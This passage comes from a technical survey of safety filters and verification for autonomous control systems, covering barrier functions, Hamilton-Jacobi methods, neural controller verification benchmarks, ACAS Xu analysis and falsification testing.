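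### Automatic ground collision avoidance

F-16 fighters have carried a supervisor of this kind since autumn 2014, with the pilot as the primary controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously predicts the path of one fixed recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g. If that path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain in a stored elevation map, the system flies the manoeuvre. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

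In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while the instructor called three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues report that the developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot said during development that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them unprotected. To find out how late the system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded from the results that a recovery would not bother an alert pilot if it began less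 than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 m in that time.

Auto GCAS is also designed not to act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit, for example, could otherwise cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

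The ASTM standard F3269 for unmanned aircraft describes run-time assurance based on the Simplex architecture. Its second version also allows for other kinds of filter.

### Acting when the Hamilton-Jacobi value nears zero

The Hamilton-Jacobi value function V can supply both the monitor and the backup controller. If the horizon is long enough, the sign of V separates safe states from those where safety can no longer be guaranteed. Solving the equation for V also gives the best escape manoeuvre. At each decision, the filter looks up V at the current state. If V is above a small threshold, the filter passes on the proposed input. Otherwise, it applies the escape manoeuvre.

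The threshold must be at least as large as the most V can fall before the filter runs again. For the braking car, V = s − v²/(2b). If the filter runs ten times a second and the car accelerates from 20 m/s at 2 m/s², V falls by about 2.5 m between runs. With a threshold of that size, the filter does nothing until the car is 27.5 m from the obstacle and then brakes fully. A filter that waited much longer would let the car enter the backward reachable tube. This design interferes as little as possible, but it intervenes as abruptly as the Simplex architecture.

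It also requires V, which depends on where the obstacles are. Derajić (2026) notes in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that recomputing V for every newly observed environment takes too much computation for a moving robot, and instead trains neural networks in advance on solved reachability problems. At run time, a network receives the observed obstacles and returns an estimate of V. This estimate equals a directly computed quantity, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, minus a correction that is never negative.

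Even when the network is wrong, this estimate never labels a position inside an observed obstacle as safe, but it can underestimate the distance a fast robot needs to stop. In simulations and in hardware experiments with ground and aerial robots, the networks avoided collisions better than purely geometric and hand-designed methods. At first, a grid solver limited the training data to simple robot models. A search over extreme control inputs later extended the approach to systems with up to 13 state variables.

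### The control barrier function filter

To intervene more gradually, the filter can limit how fast the safety margin shrinks. Let h be a function of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. It is a *control barrier function* if, at every state in the set, at least one available input satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Under this condition h never falls below h(0)e^(−αt), so it cannot become negative. Far from the boundary, h is large and the condition restricts little. On the boundary it becomes Nagumo's requirement that the system must not move outwards.

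At each instant, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise |u − u_proposed|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh and the limits on u

The safety filter leaves the proposed input unchanged if it satisfies the safety condition, and otherwise applies the closest input that does. If the input enters the equations of motion linearly, finding that input is a quadratic program, which computers solve very quickly.

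For the braking car, take h = s − v²/(2b) and write a for the acceleration. The gap shrinks at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate a, so

dh/dt = −v − va/b

The condition then becomes

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

Let α be 1 per second, b be 8 m/s² and v be 20 m/s. At 50 m from the obstacle, h is 25 m and the car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At 45 m, it may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 30 m, h is 5 m and the car must brake at 6 m/s² or more. At 25 m, h is zero and the car must brake at the full 8 m/s².

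A larger α delays the intervention. With α = 2, the car may hold 20 m/s until it is 35 m from the obstacle, but it then has to brake harder. Hobbs and colleagues simulated a car driving toward a wall with both kinds of filter, each making ten decisions a second. The barrier function filters intervened more smoothly than the switching filters and were slightly more conservative.

### When the brakes are weaker than the model

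Suppose the real brakes deliver only 7 m/s², while the filter still calculates with 8. From 20 m/s the car then needs 28.6 m to stop. If the obstacle is 25 m away, the condition requires 8 m/s², but the brakes deliver only 7 and the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. At 28 m a collision is already unavoidable, but the filter does not detect this because the calculated h is still 3 m and the condition requires only 6.8 m/s², which the brakes can deliver.

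Whether a normal approach ends in a collision depends on how the brakes fall short. Suppose the primary controller tries to hold 20 m/s. The filter starts braking at a gap of 45 m and increases the deceleration to a peak of about 6.5 m/s², so brakes that respond normally up to a limit of 7 m/s² still prevent a collision. But if the brakes deliver only seven-eighths of every requested deceleration, the car hits the obstacle at about 2 m/s, even though the filter keeps reacting to the true gap and speed. An error in the measured gap can also cause a collision.

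The simplest remedy is to design for the worst case. With b = 7 in the filter, the car at 20 m/s may accelerate at no more than 0.5 m/s² when it is 50 m away, and it always keeps the extra 3.6 m of stopping distance, even if its brakes are perfect. More generally, the filter can require the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within the assumed bounds. If the disturbance enters the equations linearly and its bounds form a polytope, checking the polytope's corners is enough.

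Good bounds are often hard to come by. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, estimate the necessary margin during operation. Their filter works in time steps and requires

h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ) h(current state)

where γ is between 0 and 1 and c is the margin for model error. It begins with a large value of c that is known to be sufficient and tests smaller candidates on the incoming data.

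Each candidate starts with a score of 1. In one example with a tolerated risk of 10 per cent per step, the score is multiplied by 1.05 when the candidate would have covered the observed error and by 0.55 when it would not. One failure therefore cancels the gain from about twelve successes. A candidate passes when its score reaches 20, which takes at least 62 steps. If the true risk stays at 10 per cent or more, the score has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, however often one checks it.

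When a candidate passes, we know only that its risk was low enough at some time in the past. Trakas and colleagues therefore need an assumption about how much the risk can increase later. Their guarantee applies to each step separately, so the risk of violating the barrier condition accumulates over a long run, although a single violation need not cause a collision. They tested the method only in simulation, on robots navigating corridors and mazes.

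### A humanoid robot heavier than its model

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, studied model error on TOCABI, a humanoid robot about 1.8 m tall with 33 joints. Their filter uses a very simple model in which every joint moves at exactly the commanded speed. It treats the difference between this model and the real motion as a disturbance, and compensates by tightening the barrier condition:

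dh/dt ≥ −αh + |∇h|²/ε

The extra term fully offsets speed errors of up to |∇h|/ε. If h is the distance between a hand and a wall, |∇h| is 1, so ε = 10 covers errors of up to 0.1 m/s. Larger errors can push the hand past the boundary, but only by a limited amount. The term also reduces the hand's reach. Without any error, the hand would stop 1/(αε) metres short of the wall, or 10 cm for ε = 10 and α = 1. Raising α to 10 reduces the gap to 1 cm, but a high α makes the commands change abruptly near the boundary.

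Lee and colleagues tested self-collision only in simulation. They made every part of the simulated robot 20 per cent heavier than in the controller's model and moved its hands along circles that passed through its torso. Without a filter, the left hand went more than 5 cm into the torso. An ordinary barrier function filter left about half of the collisions, whatever the value of α, and so did a version that acted on accelerations. The tightened filter with ε = 10 prevented all collisions for α up to 30. When α was 35 or higher, jerky commands caused collisions again, and a larger ε also allowed more collisions. In a walking test, the filter kept the feet apart on sideways steps that would otherwise have made them overlap by more than 3 cm.

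The experiments on the real robot tested other constraints. The robot weighed 102 kg, compared with 96 kg in its model. While TOCABI stood on one leg, the filter kept each hand within 62 cm of its shoulder, although the commanded path went farther out. In another experiment, a person controlled the robot remotely and deliberately moved its hand towards a box. The hand avoided the box in all four attempts with ε = 30, but violated the constraint in all three attempts with ε = 50.

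The deepest violation was 8 cm, measured between spheres representing the hand and the box. The sphere around the box has a radius of 11.5 cm, while the farthest corner of the box is 7.7 cm from its centre, so the spheres can overlap without the hand touching the box. The results still show how much the protection depends on a parameter that Lee and colleagues tuned by experiment. The theory limits the violation only if a bound on the disturbance is known.

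### When no available input is sufficient

A poorly chosen h can require more braking than the car can deliver, even with a perfect model. Drivers often learn to keep a gap equal to the distance they travel in a fixed time. For one second, this rule gives h = s − v, with s in metres and v in metres per second. At h = 0 the barrier condition becomes a ≤ −v, so a car at 20 m/s would have to brake at 20 m/s². If the brakes are limited to 8 m/s², the rule only works up to 8 m/s. The function h = s − v²/(2b) avoids this problem because full braking always satisfies its condition.

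Finding a usable h generally means finding a set that the system can always stay inside with its limited inputs. The Hamilton-Jacobi value function describes the largest such set, but computing it is feasible only for small models. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative that starts from a backup controller and a small backup set. The filter simulates the backup manoeuvre and imposes the barrier condition at every point along it and at its end point. This avoids the search for a large invariant set, but at every decision the filter must calculate how each point on the predicted path would shift if the current state changed slightly. The backup controller must be smooth enough to allow this calculation.

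*Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (Fikri, 2026) gives an exact test for whether any input satisfies all the barrier conditions at a given moment. If the system has a single input, each condition sets an upper or lower limit on it. The filter subtracts the highest lower limit from the lowest upper limit. If the result is negative, no input satisfies all the conditions. Otherwise, the result is the width of the range of allowed inputs.

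Fikri tested this on a simulated two-wheeled robot that balances with a motor torque of at most 1.18 N·m. In a linear model with 16 extreme combinations of model errors, the robot always had a suitable torque available and stayed safe. But the torque reached 1.173 N·m, and at one point the range of suitable torques was only about 0.007 N·m wide, or 0.3 per cent of the motor's full range, so slightly larger errors could have left no suitable torque.

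The filter also estimates the current disturbance from the robot's motion, so it only has to allow for the error in that estimate rather than the largest possible disturbance. Faster estimation reduces the error caused by changes in the disturbance, but not the error caused by a wrong model. The guarantee assumes exact measurements of the state.

Engineers can also apply Fikri's test to a whole region of states in advance, which helps them choose a strong enough motor. If the test passes, a suitable input exists everywhere in the region, but they must prove separately that the robot stays there.

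### When constraints conflict

Two constraints that are each easy to satisfy may have no common solution. When the car is 30 m from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s, the barrier function for the obstacle requires braking at 6 m/s² or more. If a second barrier function limits braking to 4 m/s² because a truck is close behind, no acceleration satisfies both constraints.

A common workaround is to add *slack variables*, which allow constraints in the optimisation problem to be violated at a high penalty. The problem then always has a solution, but it may be unsafe. Lee and colleagues did not need slack variables on TOCABI because its many joints usually offer another way to perform the same movement. They recommend slack variables for robots with fewer joints, but acknowledge that the safety guarantee may be lost.

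Another workaround is to rank the dangers. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft architecture with separate supervisors for the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. It deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so it may enter a no-fly zone to avoid hitting the ground. Separate supervisors are easier to verify and replace than a combined one. A combined supervisor can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. To guarantee that such a manoeuvre always exists, engineers have to compute a safe set for all the constraints together, which again involves all the state variables at once.

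### When the input does not appear in the first derivative

The most obvious choice of h for the car is the gap s. The barrier condition is then −v ≥ −αs, which limits the car's speed but does not contain its acceleration a. Since no choice of a can change the speed instantaneously, the filter cannot use this condition to choose a safe acceleration. The same problem arises with most position limits on machines controlled through forces.

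A *high-order control barrier function* applies the condition twice. For the car, define

φ = α₁s − v

As long as φ ≥ 0, the speed is low enough for the gap to stay positive. The derivative of φ contains the acceleration, so the filter can require dφ/dt ≥ −α₂φ, which gives

a ≤ α₂φ − α₁v

This solves the original problem but can require harder braking than the car can deliver. At φ = 0, the car has to brake at α₁v, which is 20 m/s² when α₁ = 1 and the speed is 20 m/s. Keeping the braking within 8 m/s² at that speed requires α₁ to be at most 0.4, and the car then has to be at least 50 m from the obstacle, twice its actual stopping distance. The function s − v²/(2b) requires only 25 m because it accounts for the strength of the brakes.

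Fikri uses the same construction for the balancing robot, but only for constraints whose second derivative contains the input. If the input appeared only in a higher derivative, the filter would also need bounds on how fast the uncertain quantities change.

### A quadruped that has to jump

Stopping is nearly always safe for a car but not for a robot in the middle of a jump, and a filter that only avoids danger may prevent the robot from ever jumping. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for tasks in which the robot must reach a target safely and then stay safe there. The paper reports a test on the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had to cross a 25 cm gap. The primary controller could only make the robot walk towards the other side.

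The filter combines Hamilton-Jacobi values with a barrier condition. One value function identifies the states on the far side where the robot can stay safe indefinitely. The other identifies the states from which the robot can reach those safe states, and counts a landing that would end in a fall as a failure. At each step, the filter changes the proposed action as little as possible while keeping the relevant value high enough under the worst disturbance. Neural networks learn the values by trial and error in simulation, so the filter needs no equations of motion.

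Oh and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated episodes with each of three filters, while a trained adversary pushed the robot's body with forces of up to 30 newtons. The table shows the percentage of episodes with each outcome.

| What the filter takes into account | No failure | Reached the far side | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding failure | 85.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Avoiding failure and reaching the far side | 63.4 | 87.4 | 63.3 |
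| Avoiding failure, reaching the far side and staying safe there | 86.9 | 89.7 | 86.9 |

The filter that only avoided failure was nearly as safe as the full version but hardly ever completed the task. The results were similar in 1,000 simulated races between small model cars. Both filters avoided collisions in about 98 per cent of races, but the full version averaged 9.6 successful overtakes per race, while the filter that only avoided failure averaged 1.0.

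Oh and colleagues prove that, with exact value functions, the filter preserves the robot's ability to complete the task from almost every state in which this is possible, but it does not force the robot to complete it. The proof does not extend to learned values, and 13 per cent of the simulated jumps failed. The real Go2 crossed the gap, landed and stayed upright, but they do not report the number of attempts, so the hardware result does not show how reliable the jump is.

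## Verifying a neural network inside the control loop

A safety filter works without analysis of the controller, but it needs a safe set that suits the machine, and its interventions disrupt the controller's work. If the controller is a neural network, engineers can instead try to prove that the closed loop is safe without a filter. A trained network is a fixed, usually long formula. Each *neuron* computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies an *activation function*. A common choice is the *ReLU*, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

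### Pushing a set of states through a network

Suppose a car is x metres to the right of the centre of its lane, and a network with two neurons chooses its sideways speed u, which is positive to the right:

u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1)

Within a metre of the centre, this gives u = −x, so the car moves back towards the centre. Farther out, the speed stays at 1 m/s. If x can lie anywhere between −2 and 2 m, the true range of u is −1 to 1 m/s.

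An exact method splits the set wherever the input of a neuron changes sign. Here the splits are at x = −1 and x = 1, and the network is linear on each of the three pieces. Each neuron can double the number of pieces, so a network with v neurons can produce up to 2ᵛ sets, as Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) note in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*. For 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Other exact methods represent the two states of each neuron by a binary variable and pass the problem to an optimiser. Checking even simple properties of a network is NP-complete (Tran and Xiang, 2020, *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*), so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

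Interval arithmetic is much faster. The first neuron's input lies between −1 and 3, so its output lies between 0 and 3, and the second neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. Combining these ranges gives a u between −2 and 2, twice as wide as the true range. No single x can produce the lower limit, because it requires an output of 3 from the first neuron, which occurs at x = 2, and an output of 0 from the second, which occurs only when x ≤ 1.

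*Linear relaxation* keeps track of such connections. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain the version used in the verifier α,β-CROWN in their tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. If a neuron's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number r, its output lies between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ r(z − l)/(r − l), for any α between 0 and 1

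In the example, the upper line for the second neuron is 0.25x + 0.5. The first neuron has a negative weight in the formula for u, so an upper bound on u needs its lower line, α(x + 1):

u ≤ 1 − α(x + 1) + 0.25x + 0.5

With α = 0.25, the terms in x cancel, leaving u ≤ 1.25. The same calculation for the lower bound gives u ≥ −1.25. In a deeper network, the program starts at the output and substitutes linear bounds layer by layer until the result depends only on the input. This takes about as long as computing a gradient during training. The program can also adjust each α to tighten the bound. Every α in the permitted range gives a valid bound, so a poor choice only makes the result more conservative.

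If the bound is still too loose, the program splits the input range. For x between 0 and 2, the first neuron is always active, and the best lines give the exact range of u, from −1 to 0. The other half gives 0 to 1. Bounding, splitting and discarding the pieces that pass is called *branch and bound*. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once, but the number needed can still grow exponentially with the number of input variables.

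Curves can follow an activation function more closely than straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, Kochdumper and colleagues' method can replace ReLU(z) with the parabola 0.25(z + 1)², which is never too low and at most 0.25 too high. The narrowest band between two parallel lines that contains ReLU over the same range has a height of 0.5. The method passes the parabola and its error bound to the next layer using polynomial zonotopes, which can represent curved sets.

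Many tools approximate smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), with Taylor polynomials. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows why this fails on wide sets. The sigmoid's denominator is zero at the complex number z = πi, so its Taylor series around zero converges only for inputs smaller than π in magnitude. If a neuron's input ranges from −4 to 4, adding terms eventually makes the approximation worse.

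Chebyshev approximations fit the whole interval at once and have no such limit. Xie and Alanwar compared them with Taylor polynomials on neural controllers that must stabilise a cart by rotating a weight. At degree 4, they could prove properties for initial sets 25 to 67 per cent wider with Chebyshev polynomials than with Taylor polynomials. Interval arithmetic proved none of the safety specifications in their main comparison. All these proofs are for discrete-time models and do not bound how far those models differ from continuous motion.

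### Why bounding the network alone is not enough

Suppose the two-neuron controller chooses a new sideways speed u every half second, so an offset of x becomes x + 0.5u at the next step. If the car starts with an offset between −2 and 2 m, the largest possible offset falls to 1.5 m after one step and to less than 1 cm after ten.

If a program computes the exact range of u, from −1 to 1 m/s, and passes only this range to the model of the car, the next offset appears to lie between −2.5 and 2.5 m. The range grows by half a metre on each side at every step and extends 7 m to each side after ten steps. The analysis of the network is correct, but the program discards the information about which speed belongs to which position, so it also includes the case of a car 2 m to the right of the centre steering farther right.

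The program therefore has to keep u as a function of x. With suitable values of α, the linear bounds become

−0.5 − 0.75x ≤ u ≤ 0.5 − 0.75x

Write the offset as x = 2a, with a between −1 and 1. The bounds then say that u = −1.5a + 0.5e, where e also lies between −1 and 1 and covers the relaxation error. The next offset is

2a + 0.5(−1.5a + 0.5e) = 1.25a + 0.25e

which lies between −1.5 and 1.5 m, exactly the true range. On their own, these lines would bound u only between −2 and 2, which is worse than the earlier result of ±1.25. The best relaxation therefore depends on what the program will do with the result.

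Kochdumper and colleagues' algorithm, which they built into the tool CORA, does this at every control step:

1. Push the current set of states through the network to obtain a set of actions.
2. Join the two sets, keeping shared coefficients such as a.
3. Propagate the joined set through the equations of motion until the next decision, with the action held constant.
4. Drop the action and repeat.

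Tools that represent the network and the physical system with different types of set have to convert between them. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, warn that such conversions lose dependencies in every control cycle, and that the accumulated error quickly makes the result useless. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) also reports that early combinations of network and system analysis often suffered from large over-approximation errors. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) addresses the problem by using the same symbols throughout the loop.

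Dependencies also extend across time. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) treat all the control steps as one long formula. By default, their program CLIPPER encloses the states after each step in a box, which is fast but discards the relations between variables and between steps. If the boxes are too large to prove the requirement, CLIPPER computes linear bounds in terms of the initial state. It can also split the set of states at an intermediate step. In two tests with 96 pieces, splitting only the initial set gave a final set with 1.4 to 1.7 times the volume obtained by also splitting at an intermediate step.

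Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on discrete-time versions of 12 problems from the 2025 ARCH competition. CLIPPER proved six of the eight requirements that hold and computed reachable sets for the four problems whose requirements do not hold. On a unicycle model, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, compared with 3,941 and 16,348 seconds for two tools that use binary variables. CORA took 13 seconds, probably because CLIPPER's boxes are subject to the wrapping effect. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) instead combines forward and backward reachability.

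### The 2026 results for neural controllers

The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) on neural controllers covers four tools and 12 benchmarks, some with several variants. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes throughout. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the physical system, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models.

The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so it analyses a slightly different system and can reach a different result. The other three tools proved that a controller for a single pendulum meets its requirement when it acts every 0.05 seconds, while immrax found a violation under continuous feedback.

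The table lists the time in seconds that each of the other tools needed for a proof. A dash means the tool has no proof for the full initial set.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU controller | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | – | 67 | 825 |
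| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 | 135 | – |
| Robot navigation, training on sets | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | – | – | – |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | – | – |

The quadrotor has to reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 m within five seconds. Its three position and three velocity variables can each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CROWN-Reach had to divide this set into 1,024 pieces, which explains much of the difference between its time and CORA's. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for starting values between −0.004 and 0.004, a range 100 times narrower. Across six variables, this reduces the volume of the starting set to a trillionth.

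The docking problem has only four state variables and linear equations of motion, but no tool solved it in full. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the spacecraft's distance from the target. The margin is also very small for some starting states. A spacecraft 99 m away may start at 0.396 m/s, where the limit is 0.403 m/s, so even a slight over-approximation exceeds it. JuliaReach succeeded on a version with half the range of starting velocities.

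In the cart-pole problem, a cart has to balance a pole by moving back and forth. The controller makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, so it makes 500 decisions in the ten seconds the requirement covers, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. Each decision can add some over-approximation. CORA found a proof in 227 seconds with the initial set shrunk to 40 per cent of its width in each variable, or about 2.6 per cent of its volume.

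The networks in these benchmarks are small, with fewer than a thousand neurons and at most five hidden layers. Verifiers can handle much larger networks in isolation. Tran and Xiang mention work on image classifiers with tens to hundreds of millions of parameters, but that analysis covers a single pass through the network, with no physical system feeding errors back into it. The organisers reused the 2025 benchmarks, and the tools solved nearly the same set of problems. The main improvement was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

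### Looking for a violation first

Since a single bad run refutes a requirement, most of the tools look for a violation before they attempt a proof. CORA starts with random simulations. If one violates the requirement, CORA computes a reachable set around that run, because rounding and integration errors in the simulation could show a violation that does not exist. If no simulation violates the requirement, CORA tries to prove it for the whole initial set.

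A second double-pendulum controller has a stricter requirement than the first and violates it. JuliaReach confirmed the violation in 0.4 seconds by starting from the highest permitted value of every variable, while the proof about the first controller took 825 seconds. An airplane benchmark with 12 state variables also fails its requirement, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each showed this in less than seven seconds.

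Li and colleagues describe a similar sequence for α,β-CROWN. The program starts from many candidate states and follows the gradient towards smaller safety margins, which is usually more effective than choosing states at random. If it finds no violation, it tries a single pass of linear bounds and then branch and bound, during which it also searches each piece for violations. If it runs out of time, the verdict is unknown.

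### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The two navigation controllers in the table have the same architecture, and both must drive a robot around an obstacle to a goal within six seconds. The first was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, where each update depends on individual states. For the second, the training program represented the uncertainty about a state as a set, passed the whole set through the network and adjusted the weights based on the result.

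CORA had to split the initial set repeatedly to verify the first controller, and it verified the second 181 times faster. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the first controller and 25 for the second. JuliaReach and immrax verified only the second.

The two-neuron example suggests why training on sets helps. Relaxation errors come only from neurons that may switch within the current set, and they grow with the range of those neurons' inputs and the weights on their outputs. Training on sets can penalise networks that spread a small set of states into a wide range of actions. Li and colleagues note that linear bounds are differentiable, so a training program can also improve them directly by gradient descent.

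This comparison covers only two controllers, but the difference is larger than most differences between tools on the same problem. A failure to verify one network therefore does not show that the task is too hard to verify, because another network might do the same job and be much easier to analyse.

### Neural advice to climb or descend

VerticalCAS is a benchmark based on ACAS X, the airliner collision-avoidance system discussed earlier. Nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory, replace the table of scores. Every second, the network for the previous advisory selects the next advisory, which can be to climb, descend or do neither.

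In the competition's scenario, the aircraft is descending towards an intruder 129 to 133 feet below it. The two must be more than 100 feet apart in altitude at each of the next ten seconds. The full requirement covers every acceleration the pilot may choose, but the tools analysed only two fixed patterns. In one, the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, and in the other, the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder.

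CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on every case. At a descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, the aircraft meets the requirement under both patterns. At 22.5, it meets the requirement only with the middle acceleration. At 25.5 and 28.5, it violates the requirement under both patterns.

The stopping-distance formula from the braking car explains these results. In the closest case, the aircraft can descend only 29 feet before it violates the requirement. When descending at 22.5 feet per second, it needs 27 feet to stop its descent at the middle acceleration and 31 feet at the weakest. At 25.5 feet per second, it needs 30 feet even at the strongest acceleration in the benchmark. Some of the starting states at the two fastest rates therefore led to a violation regardless of what the networks advised.

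Violations are called near mid-air collisions in the benchmark, but a near mid-air collision also requires the aircraft to be within 500 feet of each other horizontally. During these ten seconds, they are still at least 15 seconds from being that close. The violations show that the aircraft came too close in altitude, and a later manoeuvre might still keep them apart.

### An early neural version of ACAS Xu

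ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, advises turns to the left or right. To save memory, its developers experimented with replacing the original table with 45 neural networks about a thousandth of its size. These networks became a standard test for verification tools, but most studies checked only properties of a single output, such as whether the network advises a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network can pass such a check and still cause a collision, because safety depends on how the aircraft moves and what advice it receives next.

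Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop under favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every command at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They avoided having to bound the networks' outputs by rounding the state to a grid before it enters the networks. Each rounded state has only one output, which the program finds by running the network, however large the network is.

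Their program works backward from the collision states. It divides them into small sets and computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each possible command. It keeps only the earlier states in which the networks would have given that command, then repeats the process. If it reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter begins, it has found a complete path to a collision.

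With a coarse grid, the program had about 1.27 million sets to check, but it usually found a collision within a minute. Rounding could have caused these collisions, so Bak and Tran replayed them with the original networks and no rounding. The aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude, which Bak and Tran counted as a collision. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder approaching from behind, and the networks turned it back into that path.

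Random simulation found such cases much less often. For aircraft that were converging vertically, 1.5 million simulations produced an average of 0.07 collisions. Even in 150 million simulations, the aircraft carrying the system never flew faster than 343 feet per second in a collision, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

Bak and Tran then limited that aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used a finer grid. The program checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and proved that no collision was possible at the one-second intervals it analyzed. The proof applies only to the system with rounding, so the guarantee holds only if the aircraft uses that version.

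## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

All the proofs so far depend on equations that describe the closed loop. The software of a driverless car is usually too large and complicated for such an analysis, but its developers can run it in a detailed simulator. Testing methods need only the simulator, because they treat the system as a *black box*. A program chooses the disturbances, runs the simulation and looks at the outcome. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides this work into three tasks: finding any run that violates the safety requirement, finding the most likely such run, and estimating the probability of a violation.

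That probability matters because many systems cannot be safe under every disturbance. Suppose the car is 30 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. Its brakes respond after a delay t of up to 0.1 seconds, then slow the car at a constant rate a between 7 and 8 m/s². The gap left when it stops is

30 − 20t − 200/a

In the worst case this is −0.57 m, so the car can hit the obstacle and no sound method will prove it safe. But if all combinations of delay and deceleration are equally likely, the car collides in only 2.0 per cent of runs.

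### How close a run came to failure

*Falsification* is the search for a run that violates the requirement. A pass-or-fail result gives the search no direction, so most methods use the *robustness* of a run, which measures how far the run stayed from a violation. It is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not. For the car, the robustness is the remaining gap. It corresponds to the score of a trajectory in the Hamilton-Jacobi game, but here the players don't have to play optimally.

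Requirements with several parts need a rule for combining margins. ACAS X, for example, has to keep two aircraft at least 500 feet apart horizontally or 100 feet apart vertically, so the margin at any moment is the larger of the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100. If the aircraft are 450 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet apart vertically, the margin is 30 feet. The robustness of a whole run is the smallest margin during that run.

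The units can distort this measure. When the aircraft are 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 80 feet apart vertically, the margin is 1,500, and the dangerous vertical distance does not affect it. Dividing each quantity by its typical range helps, but Corso and colleagues note that testers may not know that range in advance.

### Pushing the robustness below zero

Random sampling would need about 49 runs on average to find a collision in the car example. An optimiser can use the robustness of earlier runs to choose the next one. Starting from a delay of 0.05 seconds and a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², where the robustness is 2.33 m, it might proceed like this:

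| Delay (s) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Robustness (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.5 | 2.33 |
| 0.05 | 7.3 | 1.60 |
| 0.08 | 7.3 | 1.00 |
| 0.08 | 7.1 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 7.1 | −0.17 |

In harder problems, this strategy can get stuck at a point where every small change raises the robustness, even though a violation exists elsewhere. *Simulated annealing* therefore sometimes accepts a worse run. The probability of accepting a run that raises the robustness by Δ is e^(−βΔ). With β = 1, the method accepts a rise of 0.5 m 61 per cent of the time and a rise of 5 m less than 1 per cent of the time.

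An optimiser needs only one number from each simulation, which helps when a company will not reveal what happens inside its simulator. But it has to choose the whole sequence of disturbances at once. With three options at each of 20 time steps, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences.

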